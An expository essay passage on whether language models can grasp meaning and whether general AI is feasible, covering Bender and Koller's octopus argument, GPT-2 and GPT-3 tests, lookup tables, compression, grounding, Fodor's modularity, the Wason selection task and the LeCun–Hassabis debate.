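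At first A may not notice. She and B mostly exchange small talk, which O can produce because it only has to be friendly and coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But O remembers that B often answered messages about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply that O did not put there.

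Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, a useful answer requires connecting words to real things, as well as reasoning and creativity, and O could not give one.

The catapult scene combines two abilities that someone building an AI system would separate. Making the catapult requires recognising a coconut and handling a rope, but A also asked for comments, which travel down the cable as text. O might be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile and still be able to warn her that a thin rope will snap. The warning requires knowledge of how ropes behave, and some of that could be in the messages. Two islanders would not write much about ropes, but people have written a lot about them on the internet.

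Two shorter thought experiments in the same paper test a model on a connection missing from its training data. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees what any program does when it runs. The experimenter then asks it to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and their point is that the training data lack the information the tests require.

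### What happened when people tried it

In December 2019 Bender and Koller put GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, in the octopus's position by giving it the opening of a story to continue. In the story Robinson, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks a survivalist for help. They published the first five continuations. One recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Another told Robinson to place the sticks over his head, and said his heart would then stop and he would feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, his advice began "Don't worry" and included "Just hug it and die."

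Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and one completion contained no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The claim about arithmetic failed within months. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI announced in 2020. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) recounts that GPT-3 got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The sums are better evidence because they have one right answer, while the right advice about a bear depends on the species (the usual American guidance is to play dead for a brown bear and fight back against a black one). Branwen had also worked on the wording of the prompt, and Michael doubts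 that a model that needed so much help would be much use to A.

People found the same improvement on other questions. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, had published stories that GPT-2 continued absurdly. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled every one it was given. Marcus and Davis then put together 157 more tests of GPT-3 in August 2020 and still found many failures.

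Not all of these failures show what a model has learned, because GPT-2 wasn't trained to do any of these tasks. It was trained to produce likely continuations of web text, and a story about a bear on the web may well turn silly. Michael makes this point with an experiment by Allyson Ettinger on BERT, an earlier model from Google that fills in missing words. Given "A robin is not a", BERT's first two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". BERT was trained to predict what people write, and people often don't write down obvious truths. They are more likely to write that pigs fly than that pigs walk. BERT's suggestions therefore don't necessarily show ignorance of the word "not". O's task was closer to its training, since it learned from B's replies and then had to produce B's replies.

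### How far the authors can defend their claim

One defence of this view is that the training text already contains the test cases. Michael thinks that roughly recalling the National Park Service's advice on bears is little evidence that a model could handle a new emergency. This objection is fair for the bear example but weaker for addition, where a tester can easily choose numbers that nobody has ever written down together. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites language models' success at adding integers as a sign that nobody understands well what a system can or cannot learn from observation alone.

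Another defence is that developers train newer models on images and human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller had said in advance that their argument doesn't apply to such systems, because form together with grounding data might be enough to learn meaning. The success of a model trained on captioned photographs therefore doesn't count against them. But the GPT-3 of 2020 was trained without images or human feedback of this kind, so the defence doesn't apply to its sums.

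Feedback makes later results harder to interpret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. The model first gave contradictory answers, one of which was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March 2022 it gave the same sensible answer twice. Judging by the title, the suspicion is that someone had corrected it by hand. If so, a good answer to a question that critics have made famous is poor evidence of how the model handles questions they have not asked. On the other side, Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that training on feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged. He cites earlier GPT models that handled meaning about as well without such training, though he acknowledges that other philosophers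 disagree. If he is right, feedback cannot have supplied the missing meaning.

Bender and Koller also face a difficulty over what counts as pure form. They concede that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, short programs that state what another program should return for a given input. They say a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as recipes followed by complaints about how the dish turned out, and sums with their answers. Counting more of this material as grounding makes their claim easier to defend but less applicable to the models that people actually train.

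Michael defends the octopus as an illustration of what the training data lack, and says it was never meant as an exact test. He also notes that the octopus paper makes only a weak claim about performance, which is that *some* test will expose the system's lack of understanding. No number of passed tests can refute this claim, and it doesn't tell a builder which task to worry about. Bender has continued to teach the distinction between form and meaning, and in later lecture slides she says that generative AI is "definitely not" AGI.

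Bender and Koller's treatment of translation brings them surprisingly close to Searle. Researchers had trained systems to translate using separate collections of text in each language, without matched sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such a system became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else accurate translation might not require understanding. Which explanation was right would not matter to a company that sells translations.

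### Why the rulebook cannot be a list of answers

When people objected that a model might get by on an enormous amount of text, Bender and Koller answered that people constantly say new things, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They are right that memorising would not work, even for short conversations.

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that only looks up stored answers. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it would have no intelligence at all, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers. Claude Shannon and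 John McCarthy had raised the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle. Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of strings of 100 words is

10,000<sup>100</sup> = (10<sup>4</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>400</sup>.

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each atom could store one string, the table would hold one string in every 10<sup>320</sup>. Most of the strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 words, the length of a single paragraph. That is 10<sup>20</sup> strings for every atom. The table would fit only if the average number of sensible next words fell to about six.

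The same arithmetic held back early language models, which counted how often each word followed the few words before it. As Schüle explains, covering every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10<sup>50</sup> numbers, so developers typically limited their models to about three words of context. A neural network has a fixed number of weights and still gives probabilities for sequences that never appeared in its training text. It represents words that people use in similar ways by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns from one sentence carries over to many others.

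*Against LLM Reductionism*, by a writer who disclaims expertise in machine learning, rightly objects to calling language models lookup tables. A model may store particular passages word for word, but there are far too many possible conversations for it to store a reply to each. Any rulebook that someone could build, including the one in Searle's room, must likewise be vastly shorter than the list of conversations it can handle. Bender and Koller considered only whether their octopus grasped meaning or memorised replies. It could also have found rules general enough to produce replies it had never seen.

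### Whether compression amounts to understanding

Training a language model to predict the next token also makes it better at compressing text. With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty for each token is the number of bits an ideal code based on the model would need to record it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.25, for example, needs two bits. Lowering the average penalty therefore reduces the average number of bits needed per token.

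Addition shows how good compression can require functional understanding. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers up to 20 digits would need 10<sup>40</sup> entries. The method children learn at school needs 100 single-digit facts and a rule for carrying, and it gives the right answer every time. A system that used this method would have functional understanding of addition, because its internal organisation would let it handle new sums.

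Guerzhoy argues that the failed prediction about arithmetic did not account for inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns over others. A learner that prefers simple theories may settle on one that matches the world, because the world produced the data. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not touch the planets either. They tried many wrong theories, including systems of circles upon circles, and eventually found a simpler and better one. Without some preference for simplicity, the octopus would have a practically infinite number of theories about what A and B were discussing.

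Compression can still fail to produce understanding, most obviously when a simple rule fits the data for the wrong reason. Bender and Koller describe a study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in which BERT did remarkably well at judging arguments. BERT had compressed the test's quirks, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers added versions of the arguments with one part negated, so that individual words no longer gave away the answer. Another study Bender and Koller cite found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how many words they shared, and did worse than chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut.

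A model may also learn thousands of partial rules that cover common cases well and rare ones badly, which is close to what Mitchell predicted. In *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says she is not sure about using "knowing" or "understanding" for a system that does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. For a builder, the failure rate matters more than whether those words apply, because failures compound across steps. If a job takes ten steps and each succeeds independently 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

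Tests designed for people can hide gaps in a model's understanding. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that the psychologist Taylor Webb was astonished when GPT-3 solved many abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A person who solves such puzzles can usually do many other things, but a model may have used a method that works only for puzzles.

So the inference depends on which questions the model answers well. If its answers stay good when testers change the wording, the numbers and the situation in ways the training data could not have covered, the model is much more likely to be using a general method than a collection of shortcuts. A model that answers well only on familiar questions may have compressed little more than those questions. Experiments on models' internal representations can look for a general method directly.

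### Sensors, bodies and models of the world

Critics who expect ungrounded systems to fail generally want builders to ground them, though they disagree about how much grounding is needed. Bender and Koller suggest training on text together with photographs, or on conversations with a record of whether the speakers understood each other, perhaps including signs of stress or where the listener looked. They draw on research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and that infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from hearing a live speaker but not from watching a screen. These findings are better evidence about what human infants need than about what is needed by a machine that reads more in a week than a person could in a lifetime.

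Harnad and Dreyfus set stricter requirements. Harnad thinks a system's first words must rest on categories it has already learned by sensing and acting, so adding a camera at the end would be too late. Dreyfus's later view implies that a system needs a humanlike body, which very few builders would attempt just to improve a chatbot.

Mitchell's emphasis on the intuitive physics and psychology that people acquire early in life points towards a learned model of the physical world. Such a model takes the present state of a scene and a possible action, and predicts what the scene will look like next:

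next state = *f*(present state, action).

A robot with a good *f* can simulate an action before taking it. If *f* predicts that pulling out a plate will bring down the stack, the robot can lift the top plates off first. Developers can train *f* on video or on a robot's own experience, without anyone having to describe the plates in words.

The reply is that text already carries much of this structure. People write about what happens when they drop plates, tie knots and leave milk in the sun, and readers learn from text about volcanoes they will never visit. Guerzhoy asks students how the octopus might begin to learn what the messages mean. It can feel the tides, so it might work out which words have to do with tides, and go on from there to conversations about physics. Even without shared experience, it could start from numbers such as π, which would appear in messages about circles on any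 island.

Two systems from 2022 suggest how much text can contribute. DeepMind's Flamingo answers questions about pictures. Its developers kept the weights of a text-trained model fixed and trained new layers to feed it visual information. This is the opposite of Harnad's order, with words first and perception afterwards, though the developers still had to train on images and text together, as Bender and Koller would expect. Google's SayCan used a language model to choose the next step for a robot, multiplying two estimates:

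score = P(the step helps with the request) × P(the robot can carry it out here).

The first estimate came from the language model, and the second from the robot's training and its camera. Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might rate "use the vacuum cleaner" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.4. If the robot has no vacuum cleaner, vacuuming scores 0.6 × 0 = 0. If it finds sponges nine times out of ten, finding a sponge scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot goes to look for one.

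The system learned from text that sponges help with spills, but it could not have learned from any amount of text whether there was a sponge in the kitchen that afternoon. Builders have largely accepted that a machine needs some way to find out such things. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), extends the term "large language model" to systems that process images and tool commands, and defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. It is much less clear whether a machine also needs senses to acquire general knowledge. A developer can test this for a particular job by training one version with video and another without, then giving both the same unfamiliar tasks.

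## The view that minds are collections of special-purpose modules

Critics such as Harnad and Bender think a learning system needs more than text to learn from. Other writers doubt that a single learning system could acquire all the abilities of a human mind, whatever it learned from. They think the mind consists of many mechanisms, each suited to one kind of problem. This idea grew out of a narrower claim about seeing and hearing.

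### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who argued with Searle about robots, described a kind of mental system that he called a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine marks by which he recognised one:

- It handles a restricted subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences (domain specificity).
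- It starts automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
- The person is aware of its results but not of the steps that led to them.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
- It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind (encapsulation).
- Its outputs are "shallow", meaning cheap to compute and fairly general. A visual module might classify something as a dog or a chair, but not as a proton.
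- It has its own brain circuitry.
- It can break down alone, as when brain damage leaves someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise normal.
- It develops on a typical schedule, as language does in children.

A system needs most of these marks to count as a module, but not all of them. Fodor gave encapsulation the most weight.

He thought that perception and the basic processing of language are modular, and visual illusions show why. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines knows that they are equal, but they still look unequal because the visual system can't use that knowledge. This limit has an advantage, because a system that consults less information can finish sooner.

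Some experiments fit the theory less well. When researchers replaced one speech sound with a cough, listeners filled in the missing sound without noticing. In "The \*eel is on the axle" they heard "wheel", and in "The \*eel is on the orange" they heard "peel", so what they heard seems to have depended on the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Fodor's defenders answer that many such effects come from judgement or attention. For example, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The difference disappeared when researchers in a later study told people to go only by how far away the target looked.

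A builder of general AI can leave this dispute to psychologists, since a narrow vision system can supply information to a reasoner that handles any subject. Fodor's claim about reasoning matters much more.

### Why Fodor thought that reasoning is different

The mind has to combine information from the senses with what the person already knows, and decide what to believe and do. Fodor called the parts that do this central systems, and he argued that they can't be modules.

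Fodor's reason was that almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other. He called reasoning with this property "isotropic". Suppose someone wants to know whether a restaurant will be open tonight. The sign on the door matters, but so might a public holiday, a football final or a wedding in the cook's family. The same is true in science. In the nineteenth century, physicists' estimates of the age of the Sun seemed to leave too little time for evolution, so a calculation about heat counted as evidence about the history of life.

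He also called belief "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for a hypothesis depends on all of a person's beliefs. A hypothesis is simple or far-fetched only in relation to everything else the person accepts. An encapsulated system cannot access all of those beliefs, so it cannot make such judgements.

Fodor then needed a claim about computation, which he developed most fully in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). A program responds to the form of symbols and handles only a few at a time. The sentence "There will be no wind tomorrow" has the same form whoever thinks it, but it upsets the plans of someone who means to sail to Chicago and not those of someone who means to drive. Nothing in the sentence shows which case applies, so a program has to examine the plans too, and then whatever the plans depend on.

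Examining every combination of beliefs soon takes too long. If a person has 100,000 beliefs, a program can compare a new one with each of them almost instantly. But beliefs often matter together, and 100,000 of them form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three. At a billion checks a second, the groups of three alone would take nearly two days.

Fodor concluded that nobody has a computational account of general thought. His "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" is that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

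### What his argument would mean for general AI

Fodor's argument does not establish that general thought is something other than computation. If it did, no program could reproduce general thought, and general AI on digital computers would be impossible. A computer can find the sum of a million numbers by adding one at a time, even though the sum depends on every one of them. A program can likewise work out a global property, such as how long or complicated a theory is, through many small local steps, though it is difficult to do this in a reasonable time.

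His more modest conclusion, that nobody understands how general thought works, would be a serious obstacle for anyone who had to write a reasoning program from a theory of reasoning, as Schank and others who wrote their programs by hand did. Developers of language models don't need such a theory, because training adjusts the weights without anyone having to specify how botany should bear on astronomy. In the simplest design, every weight is used to compute every token, so what the model learned from a botany textbook can affect its answer about a star without a search through beliefs one at a time.

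This doesn't show that language models weigh evidence well, and Fodor did not expect neural networks to solve his problem. But a machine could do some global reasoning even if he was right that nobody understands how it works. Developers already build models without being able to explain in detail how they do most of what they do.

### The claim that the whole mind is modular

Other researchers kept Fodor's modules for perception but rejected his account of reasoning. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that the parts of the mind that reason, plan and decide are modular too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers later gave the longest defence of this view, which philosophers call massive modularity.

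Supporters of this view require less of a module than Fodor did. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers allowed reasoning modules to take beliefs as inputs, but suggested that these modules could still be fast, automatic and largely innate. By 2006 he had dropped most of those requirements too. He also weakened encapsulation, so that a module could use some outside information but not all of it. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban make functional specialisation the central idea and complain that critics of massive modularity fail to engage with it. On that definition, modules could share a great deal of information and still be modules.

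Fodor and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because he denied that reasoning happens in sealed-off modules and many of them don't claim that it does.

Carruthers argues that evolution builds complex systems through small changes, which requires parts that can change separately. Otherwise, an improvement to memory might ruin vision. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that complex systems often evolve without separate parts. For instance, the number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make its left and right sides match.

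Carruthers also argued that a mental process can finish in time only if it cannot access much of what the mind contains. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that having access to information does not mean reading all of it. For example, someone looking for a cookbook can go to any shelf in a library without opening every book. His reply also weakens Fodor's worry about time, though it does not explain how a reasoner finds the relevant information.

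### Three arguments against general-purpose minds

The argument for modular minds that matters most for AI is older than Carruthers's. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved, because it could not have solved the problems our ancestors had to solve, such as finding food, avoiding predators and poisons, choosing mates and dealing with cheats.

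They illustrate the advantage of specialisation with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If vervets had only one alarm call, those that heard it would not know which of these to do.

Cosmides and Tooby first argue that no single measure of success works in every domain. A creature that learns by trial and error needs some way to recognise an error, and what counts as an error varies by domain. Suppose one of our ancestors had learned that it is bad to have sex with relatives. If she generalised this and avoided relatives altogether, she would stop helping them, which would also be bad for the survival of her genes. In trade, the error is being cheated. They conclude that a mind needs a separate mechanism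 wherever the definition of success differs.

They also argue that some important facts are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Their main example is a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

C < r × B,

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings, r is ½. If helping her brother costs a woman 1 unit and brings him 3, the rule favours helping, because 1 is less than 1.5. If it brings him only 1.5 units, the rule is against it, because 1 is more than 0.75.

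The woman couldn't learn this rule from anything she can see, and her family would teach her a different one. Her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who encourage any help that brings more benefit than cost, including the help worth 1.5 units. Natural selection can find the rule because it acts on differences in the results of behaviour across thousands of generations.

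The last argument is combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets more complicated. Cosmides and Tooby define a truly general mechanism as one with no built-in content to guide it, so it must evaluate every alternative it can define. Imagine a forager who describes plants by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are bitter, hairy or red. That gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, kinds of plant. A complete rule about poison labels each kind as safe or poisonous, so there are

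2<sup>1,024</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>

possible rules. Suppose she finds out the truth about 500 kinds without dying. She can discard every rule that got one of them wrong, but 2<sup>524</sup> rules are left. For any kind she hasn't tried, exactly half of those rules label it safe and half label it poisonous. She has learned nothing about the next plant.

If she considers only rules that depend on a single feature, such as "bitter plants are poisonous", she has only 20 candidates. If one of them is correct, she can identify it by testing five well-chosen plants. An inborn suspicion of bitter tastes might reduce the number of tests further. Cosmides and Tooby think humans evolved knowledge of this kind separately for each domain. They allow that some mechanisms may be general, as long as these work alongside many specialised ones.

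### The evidence from four cards

The best-known evidence for massive modularity comes from the selection task, a reasoning puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. The experimenter shows participants four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, G, 7 and 8. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other".

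The answer is A and 8, because only a card with an A and no 7 would break the rule. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, put the usual success rate at about 10%. Most people choose A and 7, or just A. They do much better with a rule like "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". When asked to find lawbreakers, most correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same.

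People might just be used to thinking about drinking laws. To rule this out, *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) used unfamiliar, invented rules, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. One story presented the rule as a social contract, with cassava root as a rationed benefit and the tattoo as the requirement for getting it. Another presented the same rule as only a description, explaining, for example, that men with tattoos live in a different place and may just eat what grows there.

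Each of Cosmides's first two experiments used 24 Harvard students. Every student did four tasks: an unfamiliar social contract, an unfamiliar description, a familiar description about transport, and an abstract problem. In the first experiment, 75% chose the correct cards for the unfamiliar social contract. In the second, where the contract was a private exchange between two people, only 25% chose correctly for the unfamiliar description. The broad pattern was the same in both experiments.

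She also reversed the contract to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, one should now check the men with tattoos and those not eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still check the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos. Her theory predicted this illogical choice, and she reports that all eight of her critical tests supported it. She took these results as evidence that people have a mechanism specialised for detecting cheats.

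Sperber and colleagues offered a rival explanation, that people choose cards by testing whatever consequence of the rule comes to mind first as they try to understand it. "If A, then 7" normally makes people think of cards with an A and a 7, so they check those. They will choose correctly if the story makes them understand the rule as denying that a particular combination exists. Rules about cheating do this, but many other rules can too.

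Their four experiments produced high success rates with no social exchange at all:

| Rule that readers heard as a denial | Correct | Comparison | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in a sect who have children have had sex (the leader is denying rumours of virgin mothers) | 78% | Standard letters and numbers | 26% |
| Male volunteers for childcare are married (a clerk doubts that bachelors would offer) | 65% | Male volunteers are dark-haired | 16% |
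| People of working age have jobs (a prince is denying unemployment) | 70% | People over 65 have no jobs | 25% |
| Cards with a 6 have an E on the back (a repaired machine has stopped printing errors) | 57% | The same rule, with no breakdown in the story | 5% |

The last experiment is the most convincing, because the rule was the same in every version and had nothing to do with people. The successful version included the breakdown and also mentioned only two numbers and two letters, which made the forbidden combination easier to imagine. With just one of these changes, the success rate was 38%. Each version had only 21 students, but the difference between 57% and 5% is large.

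These results show that the selection task alone cannot establish a cheat-detection module, though one may still exist. Sperber and colleagues say that the comprehension processes they describe might be specialised too. Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied in 2000 that specialised mechanisms take over before general comprehension can determine the answer. Sperber and Girotto rejected this argument in *Use or misuse of the selection task* (2002). Supporters of the module have since reported that people search for violations of an exchange rule when someone may be cheating on purpose, but not when the violations are accidental. However, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties, so the supposed module does not seem to be impaired on its own.

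Either result would be about how people reason, and an AI wouldn't need to reason the same way to solve the puzzle. Once someone has identified the two halves of the rule, a very short program can solve every version by turning over the cards that could show the rule has been broken. It doesn't need a module for detecting cheats or a theory of what the experimenter found relevant.

### Whether general AI is infeasible

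Some people infer from massive modularity that general AI is infeasible. If there is no general mechanism to discover, engineers would have to reproduce a huge number of special ones, many of which nobody has identified. Cosmides and Tooby found it hard to imagine any domain-general computational system solving even one of our ancestors' problems, though they did not conclude that general AI is infeasible. One test of the three arguments is whether they would have ruled out language models, which learn about a very wide range of subjects through one procedure.

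The first stage of training a language model uses the same measure of success whether the text is a recipe, a court judgment or advice about snakes: the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Cosmides and Tooby could fairly object that their argument was about action, and that predicting what people write about their relatives is different from knowing how to treat one's own. Developers do have to supply other standards later, such as whether code works or a reply is tactful, but feedback on both can adjust the same weights. Different standards of success require different training signals, but not necessarily separate mechanisms.

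A language model isn't limited to one lifetime of experience. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an above-average reader would need 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of a current model, or roughly 60 to 600 lifetimes of 80 years. The text includes reports of snakebites, studies of inbreeding and explanations of Hamilton's rule itself. The argument still implies that a general learner with only one person's experience, such as a robot that had to learn everything for itself, would miss a great deal.

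**Combinatorial explosion.** The argument is sound for a learner that treats all possible rules alike, such as the forager with 2<sup>1,024</sup> of them. No working system learns that way. Training a neural network does not involve listing the possible rules, and the network's inductive bias narrows them down. That bias need not be specific to any subject. The forager's preference for rules with one feature contains no knowledge of plants, and she could use it just as well to learn which clouds bring rain. Cosmides and Tooby infer that because a learner needs some guidance, it needs guidance specific to each domain. Language models are evidence against that inference.

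The best defence of the modular view is that people wrote the text language models learn from. If human minds have specialised mechanisms for grammar, kinship and cheating, the results are all over the internet, and a model trained on them benefits from what evolution produced. This may well be true, in which case the success of language models doesn't refute the modular account of how human minds evolved. It doesn't make general AI any less feasible, because the text is available to anyone training a model.

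Human abilities are also evidence against the pessimistic inference. People write software and do statistics, which no hunter-gatherer needed to do. Cosmides and Tooby agree that our evolved mechanisms can solve problems they did not evolve for, though often badly. If human minds are modular, then modularity does not prevent general intelligence in the broad sense, because people can learn such a wide range of new tasks.

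### Whether builders must assemble it from parts

A less pessimistic conclusion is that general AI is possible, but only as an assembly of many specialised parts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a mind of this sort in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his account, a child builds a tower of blocks through many simple "agents". One finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, and none of them could build a tower alone. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the variety of such parts, not from any one principle.

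The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar picture from biology. Many single-celled organisms can live in varied surroundings because they make far more enzymes than they need in any one place. Hanson suggests that the human brain is general because it has an extra-large set of mental tools and simple ways to search for useful combinations. Even 100 tools would allow 100<sup>5</sup>, or 10 billion, sequences of five. If no grand theory of intelligence turns up, he expects AI to improve fairly gradually as builders collect more and better tools.

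Language models only partly fit this view. Their developers got a wide range of abilities from one training procedure rather than adding them one by one, but a trained model may still contain many specialised tools that nobody designed. Minsky and Hanson could therefore both be right about what a general intelligence contains and still mislead builders about how to make one.

Salatiello argues for modular design more directly, on the grounds that current systems need too much data and energy. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in 18 years. Salatiello also appeals to the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of any single learning method, to argue that researchers should build modules for particular problems. In simplified form, the proposed structure is

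f(x) = g(r(x)),

where x is the input, r is a router that chooses which modules to use, and g combines their outputs. Given a photograph and a question about it, r might choose a vision module and a language module.

The router can save a lot of computation. If a model has 64 modules of equal size and uses four of them for each input, it does one-sixteenth of the work of running them all. Salatiello notes that such all-or-nothing choices make the model harder to train, because the usual method of gradual adjustment does not work on them directly. A router that mixes the outputs of all the modules avoids this difficulty but saves no computation. Modularity matters to design in this sense, because a developer has to weigh ease of training against savings in computation.

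It is harder to show that general AI *must* be modular. Brains differ from GPT-3 in many ways besides their modules, including the head start that evolution gave them, so comparing their energy use doesn't show how much of the difference is due to modules. Salatiello also counts the stacked layers of an ordinary neural network as modular. By that standard, the models being criticized are already modular, and the advice to build modular systems rules out almost nothing. If "module" means a separately designed part for each kind of problem, the advice is much more specific, but the breadth of language models counts against it. Even if brains work that way, machines may not have to. Deep Blue reached the top level of chess without choosing its moves as human champions do.

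### How special-purpose parts can be general together

The remaining view is that modular minds imply nothing about whether AI can be general, because a collection of narrow parts can be general as a whole. Ordinary computers prove this is possible. One circuit adds, another compares, and the memory only stores data, yet together they can run any program that fits in the memory.

Many collections of special-purpose modules are not general. A system made up of Deep Blue, AlphaFold and a spam filter could play chess, predict protein structures and filter spam, and adding another special-purpose program would add only one more ability. Nothing in the system could learn a new card game or use one program's results to help another.

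Fodor raised a version of this problem against massive modularity. If every part of the mind is specialised, something has to send each piece of information to the right part, and it would apparently have to be general. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett replied that nothing has to direct the information. Modules could post their results in a shared workspace, and each of the others could respond only to results of the right form, as an enzyme acts only on molecules that fit it. A similar problem is how the mind combines results from different subjects. Carruthers suggested that people do this through language, because a single sentence can bring together ideas from several modules.

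Engineers have tried something like Carruthers's suggestion. In Google's SayCan, a language model helped choose among a robot's separately trained skills, each described in words. The robot could respond to a spilled drink by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person, even if nobody had trained those skills together. A team that builds an AI system from specialised parts should therefore test it on jobs that need combinations nobody planned, since the system could fail at those even if every part works when tested separately.

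## Whether any intelligence is general

A collection of narrow parts can be general only if anything can be. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that nothing is, including the human mind. In December 2025 he argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. If LeCun is right, companies that say they are building general AI are either pursuing an impossible goal or using the wrong name for a possible one. Using the wrong name might cost them nothing, but pursuing an impossible goal would waste a great deal of money.

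### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the debate. LeCun told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only feels general from the inside. His example was chess, which people are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to explore a huge tree of possible moves as a strong program does. He also cited Moravec's paradox, which is that machines mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

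Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought brains and large AI models both come close to this. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

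In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They wrote that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Counting shows that the sliver is tiny. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, black-and-white images of ten pixels by ten. Each could go into one of two piles, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup> ways to sort them all. Suppose a brain could store 10<sup>15</sup> bits (the exact figure hardly matters). It would have at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>15</sup> possible states, and it could not learn more ways of sorting than it has states. Written in binary, the number of ways to sort the images would have about 10<sup>30</sup> digits, while the number a brain could learn would have at most about 10<sup>15</sup>.

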